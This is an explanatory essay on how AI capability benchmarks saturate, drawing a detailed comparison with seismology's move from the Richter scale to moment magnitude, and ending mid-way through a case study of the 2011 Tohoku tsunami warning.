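# When capability scores top out: what the move from the Richter scale to moment magnitude suggests for AI evaluation

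## Ceiling effects and the proposal borrowed from seismology

AI developers and outside evaluators mostly use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model solves. When the models being compared all solve nearly every task, their scores can barely rise even if the models improve. Statisticians call this loss of information a ceiling effect. Seismologists had a similar problem with the Richter scale, which gave the very largest earthquakes about the same number whatever their real size. They replaced it with moment magnitude, which they compute from the physical size of the slip on the fault. The question is whether AI evaluators can make a comparable change, and whether it would help.

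The question matters in practice because companies and governments now base decisions on capability measurements. Developers' safety policies and some laws set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches them or evaluators can no longer rule out that it has. A score is useful for these decisions only if it still rises with capability in the dangerous range, meaning the levels at which a model could cause or enable severe harm, for instance through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes this point. It argues that once several models have close to perfect scores, a benchmark is of little use for a safety case, the structured argument by which a developer tries to show that a model is safe enough to deploy.

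### What a score loses near the top

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on 5 of them. A model that answers those 5 correctly gets no marks for them, so the best honest score is 95. If one model errs on 1 in 50 of the sound questions and another on 1 in 500, their expected scores are 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 and 95 × 0.998 = 94.8. The tenfold difference in error rate changes the score by only 1.7 points, though it matters enormously to anyone who wants to leave the model working unsupervised.

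Chance can easily hide a gap that small. If errors are independent, the worse model will match or beat the better one in about one sitting in five. A third model, with 1 error in 5,000, would be expected to score only 0.17 of a question higher than the better one. Lower on the same scale, cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, raises the expected score from 47.5 to 90.3.

The example also has a false ceiling, since the scale runs to 100 but nobody can honestly score above 95. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering history, law, genetics and many other subjects, has had the same problem for years. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, and that the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model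 can get without cheating is roughly 93%.

When models score near the top of a test, some of their remaining errors can still be real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models, inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the answer key or removed the question if it was faulty. On most of the fifteen, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures, and the rest were real. No model scored 100% on most of the cleaned tests, although the material was as simple as school word problems. Several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. These were the models of January 2025, and newer ones may well no longer make these particular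 errors, but nobody could have seen the errors in the original scores because the wrong answer keys hid them.

While cleaning the benchmarks, they also found that on four of them, including the school-mathematics test GSM8K, the share of bad questions was larger than the share that leading models got wrong. So the models were getting credit for questions that had no sound answer or had the wrong one in the key. Some of this is probably harmless, since a model can read an ambiguous question the way its writer did, but memorised answers would produce the same pattern.

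### How many benchmarks have saturated

A measure has saturated when it no longer separates the subjects at its upper end, even if they have not reached its maximum score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rejects a raw score threshold as a general criterion, because saturation depends on whether the gaps between models are larger than the uncertainty from sampling, prompt wording and leaked test questions.

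Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number and computed it for 60 text benchmarks in wide use. Their definition has two conditions: the top models are statistically alike, and they are close to the highest level that anyone has observed on the test. If only the first holds, they speak of stagnation, which a better kind of model may later break. The index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, on a test of $n$ questions:

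$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

$SE$ is an estimate of how much the gap between the two models would vary by chance. When the gap is small relative to $SE$, $S$ is close to 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

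The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the formula weights test-set size. The formula divides by the square root of $n$ where a textbook standard error would divide by $n$, so 500 questions count as about 22. The square root is meant to stop a few huge test sets from dominating the results. With the 500 questions at full weight, the same MATH-500 scores give an index of 0.14, which falls in the "low" class, even though the gap between first and fifth is still only 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96 for a reliable difference. In the paper's own sensitivity check, full weighting keeps the benchmarks in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same class.

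The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers refresh its questions regularly, scores 0.99 on the index with its top models bunched at about 79%, which the study calls stagnation. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks have lost more of their ability to separate models, but weaker evidence for any exact share of benchmarks that have saturated.

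Its findings on benchmark design conflict with some common advice. Private test sets, which are meant to keep questions out of training data, did no better than public ones, but the sample included only 4 private benchmarks, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The finding on answer format has better support, since 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers did no better than 28 of similar age with multiple choice or similar formats. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also younger, at 33 months old on average against 49, and the apparent advantage disappeared after adjusting for age.

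Expert curation was the design choice that seemed to reduce saturation. Benchmarks written by specialists were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, although the paper treats this result cautiously because the two groups differ in age. Benchmarks with larger test sets were also less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, since $SE$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

In their slides on the study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) argue that officials who write a fixed list of benchmarks into a regulation often cannot revise the list as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that the question is settled.

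### Harder tests and how long they last

The usual remedy is to write a harder test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years, and its own hardest mathematics test fits that estimate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a collection of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The hardest take days, and Tier 4 contains the most difficult problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to the group's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

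In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%) that Epoch keeps private in FrontierMath Tier 4. It also solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The tier had lasted fourteen months. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported this result and a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to one of the few benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues had singled out for staying unsaturated.

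Epoch corrected the test partway through that climb. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch fixed 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If a correct solver would have been marked wrong on all 19, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%. The launch score of 5% would then be 8% of the sound problems, so the corrections explain very little of the rise to 97.6%. They matter more for the scores in between, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, which may have been three fifths of what anyone could have solved.

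Leaked answers could also explain the rise, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro, the spring model, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Leaks would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, though there are too few problems for the difference to mean much.

Hard tests are prone to errors like these. If a problem takes an expert days to solve, few people can check the answer. Some methods of making a test harder also raise its share of mistakes. Good models tend to be marked wrong on mislabelled pictures, so a test-maker who keeps the pictures that an existing model gets wrong will keep the mislabelled ones too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image-recognition tests built this way and found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images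 whose labels reviewers had flagged as wrong.

Scores on Epoch's next test start near zero. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored 0%. The test leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it cannot yet rank the four systems tied at zero. There is much less room on problems that mathematicians have already solved. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), which sets AI systems fresh problems from research mathematics, reported that the best system had solved 9 of 10 and that at least one system had solved each problem.

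An evaluator can also keep the old test and look at more than the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tries this with transcripts, the full record of how a model worked through a task. The paper used only questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and only the new models' correct answers to them, so correctness could not distinguish the new models. Another language model compared the transcripts in pairs, and the paper used these comparisons to predict how the new models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of that of a baseline using scores alone.

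That baseline is weak, since it gives every new model the average ability of the old ones, but the result does show that the ceiling comes more from the score than from the questions. However, the method failed when a new kind of model appeared, which is when an evaluator would most want it to work. It was calibrated on the models of late 2024 and underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering.

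### The argument from seismology

A harder test still produces a percentage score on a set of tasks, and that score still has a maximum. The proposal borrowed from seismology is to stop measuring capability this way. It is different from Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which thezvi quotes and recommends in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver ranks inventions by importance, borrowing the Richter scale's logarithmic steps and the rarity of its large values, but his ranking has nothing to do with saturation.

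1. Benchmark scores top out. As models improve, a score stops separating them, sometimes well below its nominal maximum.
2. The dangerous range lies above the point at which the scores stop separating models.
3. Seismologists had the same problem with great earthquakes, and they solved it with an anchored quantity, that is, a quantity defined by the process that produces the thing measured and not by performance on a chosen set of tasks.
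4. AI capability resembles earthquake size in whatever respects made that solution work.
5. Therefore evaluators of AI should replace benchmark scores, or at least supplement them, with an anchored quantity.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which is easy to leave unstated. Moment magnitude undoubtedly succeeded. The University of Trieste's *Seismology · Interactive Lecture* puts the plateaus of two older scales near magnitudes 6.5 and 8 and gives none for moment magnitude. But seismologists had something definite to anchor the scale to, because an earthquake is produced by rock slipping some distance over some area of a fault. A defender of the argument has to name what underlies a model's ability to write software or plan an attack, as slip underlies an earthquake.

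The claim about the dangerous range also needs more care than the claim that scores top out. A threshold requires only a yes-or-no decision, so a ceiling above it does no harm to that decision if the test still separates models just below the threshold from those just above it. By the time scores bunch at the top, the safeguards should already be in place. A ceiling below the threshold is a problem because a model with a full score could be either safe or unsafe to release. Counting saturated benchmarks does not show where each ceiling sits relative to the threshold, so this has to be checked for each test.

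*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests grading tasks using algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a thing is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since there is always a more complex task, such a test would never run out of hard questions, and its grading wouldn't depend on what humans find difficult. This would remove the ceiling on scores, but the result would still be a record of which tasks a model solved rather than a measure of an underlying quantity, like the one seismologists adopted.

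## How the Richter scale saturated and moment magnitude replaced it

Charles Richter, the Californian seismologist who devised the first magnitude scale, wanted a practical way to sort Southern California's earthquakes by size, and he had seven stations there with nearly identical seismographs. In *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, Richter (1935) described his definition of magnitude as partly arbitrary. He thought a scale in units of energy would be better, but he had too little data to relate his measurements to energy.

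### Richter's scale

A seismograph draws the motion of the ground as a wavy line, and Richter measured how far the line swung at its largest. This amplitude varies enormously between earthquakes, so he took its logarithm. It also shrinks with distance from the earthquake, so he needed a correction. He plotted the logarithms for a group of earthquakes from January 1932 against distance and found that the curves were roughly parallel. In other words, if one earthquake wrote a trace three times as large as another's at 75 km, it did about the same at 200 km. He could therefore merge the curves into one and tabulate it:

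$$M_L = \log_{10} A - \log_{10} A_0(D)$$

Here $M_L$ is the local magnitude, which most people call the Richter magnitude. $A$ is the largest amplitude on the standard seismograph in millimetres, and $A_0(D)$ is the amplitude that an earthquake of magnitude 0 would produce at distance $D$. Richter defined magnitude 0 as an earthquake that produces a trace of one thousandth of a millimetre at 100 km. In his example, an earthquake 225 km away produces a trace of 5 mm. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and the table gives $\log A_0$ as −3.68 at that distance, so the magnitude is 0.70 + 3.68 = 4.38. Each additional unit of magnitude means a trace ten times as large at the same distance.

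The method worked better than he had expected. For an earthquake on 15 February 1932, six stations between 39 and 345 km away recorded amplitudes from 6 mm down to 0.2 mm. The magnitudes calculated from these six readings all fell between 3.13 and 3.54.

Richter chose the word "magnitude", at a colleague's suggestion, to distinguish his scale from older intensity scales. Intensity describes how strong the shaking was at a particular place, judged from its effects there. An earthquake has one magnitude, at least in principle, but its intensity varies from town to town with distance and ground type. Intensity reports were of little use in a region where many earthquakes struck empty desert or the sea floor.

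Richter expected that converting his scale to an absolute one would only require adding a constant. That would have been right if the recorded amplitude had kept a fixed relation to the physical size of the earthquake. He knew that strong earthquakes seemed to put a larger share of their energy into long waves, but he thought this would exaggerate their magnitudes by no more than his other errors. For the greatest earthquakes, his scale instead understated the magnitude by a large amount.

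### Scales for distant earthquakes

Richter's scale covered earthquakes up to 600 km away. Within a year, he and his colleague Beno Gutenberg had extended the idea to earthquakes anywhere in the world (Okal 2019, *Energy and Magnitude*). In 1945, Gutenberg set out firmer procedures for surface waves and body waves. The surface-wave magnitude, $M_s$, uses waves that travel along the Earth's surface with a period (the time from one crest to the next) of about 20 seconds. The body-wave magnitude, $m_B$, uses waves that travel through the interior, so it also works for deep earthquakes, which produce only weak surface waves.

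In the 1960s the United States built a worldwide network of seismographs, partly to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. Its operators measured body waves at periods of around 1 second, where small events stand out better from background noise, and most of the world's stations followed. This produced a fourth scale, $m_b$, with a small b. Bormann and Saul (2009), in *Earthquake Magnitude*, give the limits of all four, using moment magnitude as the yardstick:

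| Scale | Typical period of the waves | Begins to saturate at a moment magnitude of about | Values rarely exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-period body-wave, $m_b$ | 1 s | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Richter's local magnitude, $M_L$ | 2 s | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Gutenberg's body-wave, $m_B$ | 5–15 s | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Surface-wave, $M_s$ | 20 s | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The longer the waves, the higher the limit.

### Why the scales saturate

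The definitions of these scales set no maximum, because a trace ten times as large always adds one unit. A percentage score does have a maximum, since nobody can solve more than 100% of the tasks. Hanks and Kanamori (1979) begin *A Moment Magnitude Scale* with the observation that magnitude scales have no upper limit in principle but do have one in practice. This practical limit comes from the way faults break.

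An earthquake's rupture starts at one point on a fault and runs along it at a few kilometres per second, so larger earthquakes last longer. By Bormann and Saul's rule of thumb, the rupture takes about 6 seconds at magnitude 6, 100 seconds at magnitude 8 and 400 seconds at magnitude 9.

Seismic waves much longer than the fault leave all its parts nearly in step, so they add up and their amplitude reflects the total slip. Waves much shorter than the fault come from separate patches of it, arrive out of step and partly cancel. A longer fault has more patches, so the shaking from these short waves lasts longer, but its peak hardly rises. Hanks and Kanamori conclude that for large enough earthquakes the old scales measure only the conditions under which rock fails locally, not the size of the whole rupture.

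The standard model of the source puts numbers on this. It describes how much ground displacement an earthquake produces at each frequency $f$ (the inverse of the period):

$$\Omega(f) = \frac{M_0}{1 + (f/f_c)^2}$$

$M_0$ is the seismic moment, the physical measure of size defined in the next part, and $f_c$ is the corner frequency, where the curve bends. At frequencies well below the corner, $\Omega$ is $M_0$. Well above it, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and $\Omega$ is close to $M_0 f_c^2 / f^2$.

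The corner frequency falls as earthquakes grow. Suppose that a large earthquake is a scaled-up copy of a small one, with the same stress drop, meaning the same fall in the stress on the fault. Then the length of the fault, its width and the slip all grow in proportion, each as the cube root of $M_0$, and $f_c$ falls as $M_0^{-1/3}$. At a fixed frequency above the corner, this gives

$$\Omega \propto M_0 \times \left(M_0^{-1/3}\right)^2 = M_0^{1/3}$$

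A thousandfold increase in moment therefore raises the short-period amplitude only tenfold, or one magnitude unit. The same increase would raise the amplitude of very long waves a thousandfold, or three units.

A cube root still grows, so this formula alone doesn't make magnitude level off. But $\Omega$ adds up the motion over the whole record, and part of its growth comes from shaking that lasts longer. The old scales use the peak of the trace, which grows more slowly. Okal describes a fuller model by the seismologist Robert Geller, in which the length of the fault, its width and the time each point takes to slip each have a corner frequency. As earthquakes grow past these corners, the magnitude gained for each tenfold increase in moment falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0. The model predicts that $M_s$ stops near 8.2 and $m_b$ near 6.0, a little below the highest values that seismologists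 have recorded. Adding a constant, as Richter had hoped to do, therefore could not work.

For years, many seismologists made the problem worse by measuring $m_b$ only in the first 5 seconds of the record. That window suits an explosion but ends long before a great earthquake has finished rupturing. The international monitoring centre for the nuclear test ban still used it in 2004, when an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. The first large peak came about 80 seconds into the record, and the centre measured an $m_b$ of 5.7. Seismologists now put the earthquake's magnitude at 9.3.

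Bormann and Saul report that the same scale, $m_b$, has not saturated even for the largest underground nuclear tests, at about magnitude 7, because an explosion is so small and brief that its corner frequency is far above the frequencies of the waves being measured. The point at which a scale saturates therefore depends on the kind of source as well as on the instrument.

Seismographs also had a limit that resembles a full score on a test. When a strong earthquake struck nearby, the trace could run off the edge of the record, and nobody could read its maximum. Seismologists worked around this by timing how long the shaking took to die away, and later by building digital recorders with a range about 100,000 times as wide. Writing harder questions for AI models is like widening the record, and it helps when models have answered everything correctly. But a wider record would not have fixed the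 saturated magnitude scales, because the traces of great earthquakes at distant stations already fit on the paper and were no larger than those of smaller earthquakes.

### Seismic moment

Seismologists needed a quantity that kept growing with the rupture. Seismic moment does so by definition:

$$M_0 = \mu A \bar{D}$$

Here $\mu$ is the rigidity of the rock (its resistance to being sheared), $A$ is the area of fault that slipped, and $\bar{D}$ is the average slip. Moment is measured in newton-metres, or in older papers in dyne-centimetres, which are ten million times smaller. If a fault slips twice as far over the same area, the moment doubles, and the formula does not saturate however large the earthquake is.

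Seismologists rarely get $M_0$ by measuring a fault directly. They usually calculate it from seismograms, as they do the older magnitudes, but they use waves with frequencies below the corner frequency, where the displacement spectrum is flat and its level is proportional to $M_0$. The calculation must also allow for distance, rock density, wave speed and the direction in which the waves left the fault. Alternatively, seismologists compute the seismogram that a trial earthquake would produce and adjust the trial until it matches the real one. According to *Magnitude Types*, the US Geological Survey does this for earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above, using waves with periods of roughly 50 to 2,000 seconds and choosing the range to suit the earthquake's size.

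Field evidence provides a second way to estimate the same quantity. The Fort Tejon earthquake struck California in 1857, long before Richter's network existed, but Hanks and Kanamori could list a moment magnitude of 7.8 to 7.9 for it from a study of how far the San Andreas fault had moved. Few benchmark scores can be checked this way, by someone who reaches the same number without giving the model the test.

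The new measure required advances in both theory and equipment. Hanks and Kanamori say that a scale of this kind became practical only when seismologists came to understand the spectra of earthquakes in the early 1970s. Later in the decade, better seismometers made it possible to record the very long waves properly. Richter had asked for an absolute scale in 1935, more than forty years before seismologists had one.

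### Turning moment into a magnitude

A moment of $10^{27}$ dyne-centimetres means little to anyone used to magnitudes. The seismologist Hiroo Kanamori found a way to convert it while working on a different problem, the energy of great earthquakes. Seismologists had been estimating energy $E$, in ergs, from the surface-wave magnitude:

$$\log_{10} E = 1.5 M_s + 11.8$$

If $M_s$ saturates, the energy calculated from this formula saturates too. Kanamori (1977), in *The energy release in great earthquakes*, reversed the calculation by estimating the energy from the moment and then using the same formula to find the magnitude.

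To get from moment to energy, he used the relation $E = (\Delta\sigma / 2\mu)\, M_0$, where $\Delta\sigma$ is the stress drop. It gives the energy of the seismic waves only if the friction on the fault equals the stress that remains after the slip. Seismologists had found that stress drops in large shallow earthquakes were all roughly alike, so he treated $\Delta\sigma / 2\mu$ as a constant of about 1/20,000. The logarithm of 20,000 is 4.3, which gives

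$$\log_{10} E = \log_{10} M_0 - 4.3$$

He put this into the old formula and wrote $M_w$ for the new magnitude:

$$\log_{10} M_0 - 4.3 = 1.5 M_w + 11.8$$

$$M_w = \tfrac{2}{3} \log_{10} M_0 - 10.7$$

with $M_0$ in dyne-centimetres. In newton-metres, the same scale is $M_w = \tfrac{2}{3}(\log_{10} M_0 - 9.1)$. One unit of magnitude now stands for a factor of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, in moment.

The factor of 1.5 has a weaker basis than its place in the formula suggests. Okal found that Gutenberg and Richter started with 2 in 1936, then moved to 1.8, 1.6 and finally 1.5 in 1956. Simple physical arguments give 1 or 2. In Okal's judgement, the final value came from assumptions that modern seismologists would not accept as robust, and none of the three publications they usually cite for the formula states it in that form.

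But an error in the 1.5 doesn't affect the measurement of $M_0$. It changes how many units apart two earthquakes are without changing which is larger. Moment magnitude is therefore an anchored quantity with conventional labels, which Kanamori took from the old scale to keep the numbers familiar.

### Chile in 1960 and San Francisco in 1906

The largest earthquake that instruments have recorded struck southern Chile in 1960. In round numbers, 800 km of fault slipped, over a width of 200 km and by an average of 24 m, in rock with a rigidity of $5 \times 10^{10}$ pascals. The moment is

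$$M_0 = (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (8 \times 10^5) \times (2 \times 10^5) \times 24 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ newton-metres}$$

This is $1.9 \times 10^{30}$ dyne-centimetres. Its logarithm is 30.28, two thirds of that is 20.19, and subtracting 10.7 gives 9.5, which is also Kanamori's figure. The inputs are rough, but errors in them change the magnitude little. If the real slip were only 12 m, the magnitude would drop by 0.2.

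The Chile earthquake looks much less exceptional on the surface-wave scale. Abe and Kanamori (1980), in *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977*, remeasured it using the procedure from Gutenberg and Richter's standard catalogue and got 8.5. That catalogue gives 8¼ for the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, only a quarter of a unit less, which is a factor of 1.8 in amplitude. Hanks and Kanamori put the moment magnitude of San Francisco at 7.7, almost two units below Chile, which means that the Chile earthquake's seismic moment was nearly 500 times as large.

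That ratio is only approximate. Kanamori's estimate of the San Francisco moment was about two and a half times the later one, and a US Geological Survey list, *Magnitudes of Significant Earthquakes*, now gives the San Francisco earthquake's magnitude as 7.8. Even with Kanamori's higher estimate, the Chile earthquake would be almost 200 times as large, and the surface-wave scale showed almost none of that difference.

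The new scale also changed the ranking of earthquakes by size and the record of how much energy they had released. Kanamori's list contained three dozen earthquakes between 1904 and 1969 that were larger than the San Francisco earthquake. Between 1950 and 1965, earthquakes released more than ten times as much energy a year as in the decades before or the decade after. This increase did not appear in the energies that seismologists had calculated from $M_s$.

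### Matching the new scale to the old ones

Seismologists had decades of catalogues in the old magnitudes, and building codes and hazard maps relied on them. Kanamori kept the new numbers compatible by building his scale on the old energy formula. He found that $M_w$ connected smoothly to $M_s$ for earthquakes with ruptures of about 100 km or less.

Hanks and Kanamori then compared the conversion with two others, which different researchers had obtained by plotting measured moments against the old magnitudes:

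- $\log_{10} M_0 = 1.5 M_w + 16.1$, from Kanamori's energy argument
- $\log_{10} M_0 = 1.5 M_s + 16.1 \pm 0.1$, from measurements of earthquakes with $M_s$ between 5 and 7½
- $\log_{10} M_0 = 1.5 M_L + 16.0$, from earthquakes in Southern California with $M_L$ between 3 and 7

The three lines are almost the same. A single formula could therefore replace the local magnitude for small earthquakes and the surface-wave magnitude for moderate ones, and also measure larger earthquakes, for which both scales had saturated. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the first line derives from a formula for $M_s$. But the match could still have failed if the assumed stress drop had not been about right.

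Their table of individual earthquakes shows how closely the scales matched. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 has a local magnitude of 6.4, a surface-wave magnitude of 6.6 and a moment magnitude of 6.6. For the larger Kern County earthquake of 1952, the local magnitude of 7.2 starts to fall below the moment magnitude of 7.5. Some gaps have other causes. The Point Mugu earthquake of 1973 has a local magnitude of 5.9 and a moment magnitude of 5.3, probably because its stress drop was unusually high and it produced strong short-period waves for its size.

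Seismologists could trust moment magnitude above magnitude 8 partly because it had agreed with two older scales on smaller earthquakes that all three could measure. An anchored measure of AI capability would need a similar overlap, a range where benchmarks still separate models and the new measure puts them in roughly the same order.

### What moment magnitude leaves out

A moment magnitude can still be too low if the waves used to measure it are too short. For the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, Harvard's seismologists first published 8.9 and then 9.0. Their standard procedure used waves with periods of at least 200 seconds. A rupture travels about 500 km in 200 seconds, but this one ran for more than 1,100 km. Weeks later, other seismologists analysed the slow oscillations of the whole Earth, with periods of up to 54 minutes, and got 9.3, which is nearly three times the moment of a 9.0. The Harvard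 group got the same value when they treated the earthquake as five successive ruptures. So a method of measuring moment magnitude can saturate even though the scale has no upper limit. In 2011 the Japanese authorities based a tsunami warning on a magnitude that had saturated, although moment magnitude had existed for three decades.

More fundamentally, moment doesn't determine how violently the ground shakes. Moment depends on how much rock moved and how far, while damage to buildings depends mostly on waves with periods under about 10 seconds. Bormann and Saul report that the energy radiated for a given moment can vary by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Seismologists therefore also calculate an energy magnitude, $M_e$, directly from the energy in the recorded waves.

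Two earthquakes in the same part of Chile in 1997 show how far moment magnitude and energy magnitude can diverge. One had a moment magnitude of 6.9 and an energy magnitude of 6.1, and people felt it only weakly, in a few towns. The other had a slightly larger moment magnitude, 7.1, but an energy magnitude of 7.6. It set off landslides, did widespread damage and killed people.

Moment is the better guide to tsunamis, because a tsunami depends on how much of the sea floor moves. An earthquake off Nicaragua in 1992 had a short-period magnitude of only 5.3, and the shaking was too weak to alarm people on the coast. Its moment magnitude was 7.6, and the tsunami killed almost 200 people. A single number for size cannot correctly rank earthquakes by both shaking damage and tsunami damage. A single capability score may well have the same problem, since the abilities that make a model dangerous in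 biology may differ from those that make it dangerous in cyberattacks.

Richter had wanted to base magnitude on energy, which may seem a more natural choice than moment. Energy is harder to measure, though, because most of it travels in short waves that weaken and scatter as they pass through the Earth. Okal recounts that two early estimates of the wave energy of a 1911 earthquake, by Boris Golitsyn and Harold Jeffreys, differed by a factor of more than 200. Modern digital records have made the calculation routine, but moment magnitude remains the usual standard.

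The plateau of the old scales also partly reflects a real limit on shaking. Hanks and Kanamori note that peak ground acceleration 10 km from a fault stops increasing with earthquake size above a moment of about $10^{26}$ dyne-centimetres, or magnitude 6.6. An engineer designing for that peak at one site has less reason to care whether the earthquake is a 7.5 or an 8.5, though the larger one will shake the building for longer and shake many more buildings. Before replacing a saturated measure, then, it helps to check whether the measure has failed or the quantity it measures has stopped growing.

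Intensity is still measured separately because even a perfect magnitude doesn't measure how strong the shaking was in a given town. An Italian study, *Machine learning for prompt estimation of macroseismic intensity from seismometric data*, estimates intensity from the moment magnitude and the ground motion measured at individual stations.

### A proposed revision

Some seismologists think the conversion from moment to magnitude is wrong for smaller earthquakes. Das, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *A Seismic Moment Magnitude Scale*, object that Hanks and Kanamori checked the lower part of their scale mainly against Southern California. They took 25,708 earthquakes from around the world between 1976 and 2006, fitted a line between moment and short-period body-wave magnitude, and proposed a new scale:

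$$M_{wg} = \frac{\log_{10} M_0}{1.36} - 12.68$$

$M_w$ and $M_{wg}$ give nearly the same values for the largest earthquakes but differ more for smaller ones. The 1960 Chile earthquake, 9.5 on $M_w$, would be 9.6 on $M_{wg}$, and an earthquake of $M_w$ 5.0 would be about 4.6. Across the data set, $M_w$ was on average 0.31 higher than the body-wave magnitude, whereas $M_{wg}$ differed from it by only 0.008.

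This last comparison is weak evidence, because a line fitted to the body-wave magnitudes will match them on average even if the scale is no better otherwise. The comparison with surface-wave magnitudes is more informative because the line was not fitted to them, and the average gap there shrank from 0.43 to 0.12. Das and colleagues also compared both scales with 394 measurements of radiated energy and found that $M_{wg}$ was closer in 76% of cases.

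The energy result may have a simpler explanation. In large data sets that Okal cites, the average ratio of energy to moment is about a third to a fifth of what Kanamori assumed. Any scale that gives most earthquakes lower magnitudes will therefore predict their energy better, and lowering the assumed ratio would have the same effect. $M_{wg}$ also adds no information about an individual earthquake, because both scales depend on $M_0$ alone. They rank all earthquakes in the same order, and each would have given the more destructive Chile earthquake of 1997 almost the same value as the one that people hardly felt.

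Gasperini and Lolli (2024), in *Comment on "A Seismic Moment Magnitude Scale"*, replied that no new scale was needed, and that $M_{wg}$ is not even the best choice for matching radiated energy. *Limitations of Mw and M Scales* (2025) defends the proposal, mainly by repeating that $M_{wg}$ agrees better with the older magnitudes worldwide. Both sides accept seismic moment as the underlying quantity but disagree about how closely the new scale's values should follow the old ones. The old scales also differ from each other, so no straight line can match them all.

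A few applied studies have used the revised scale. *Fuzzy C-Means clustering and LSTM-based magnitude prediction of earthquakes*, which covers the Aegean region of Türkiye, converts its whole catalogue to $M_{wg}$, and the Italian study of intensity considered it alongside $M_w$. The US Geological Survey still treats the original moment magnitude as authoritative whenever it can compute it.

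## The 2011 Tohoku earthquake: a saturated magnitude behind a tsunami warning

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the largest earthquake that instruments have recorded in Japan struck off the Tohoku region, in the north-east of the main island. Its moment magnitude was 9.0. About 20,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami that followed. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which alone issues tsunami warnings to the Japanese public, sent its first warning three minutes after the earthquake, based on a magnitude of 7.9. A moment magnitude of 7.9 would mean a seismic moment about 45 times smaller than the real one.

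After a 1993 tsunami off Hokkaido reached the coast before the warning did, the agency set itself a target of about three minutes for issuing warnings. That is too little time to simulate a tsunami across the whole coast, so the agency ran its simulations in advance. *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (Ozaki, 2011) describes a database of more than 100,000 of them. When an earthquake strikes, the system estimates its location and magnitude, finds the closest match in the database and reads off a wave height for each of 66 stretches of coast. If the estimated magnitude is too low, the wave heights will be too low as well.

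The quick magnitude, $M_j$, is calculated from the largest amplitude recorded by seismometers built for strong shaking, using waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues, in *Tsunami Warning Improvement*, compare it to Richter's scale and say it saturates at around 8.0. The agency knew about this limit before 2011 and planned to calculate a moment magnitude about 15 minutes after any large earthquake, then correct the first warning if necessary.

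### The first hour

The three prefectures nearest the earthquake were Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima.

| Time | Event | Forecast height in Iwate / Miyagi / Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake begins | |
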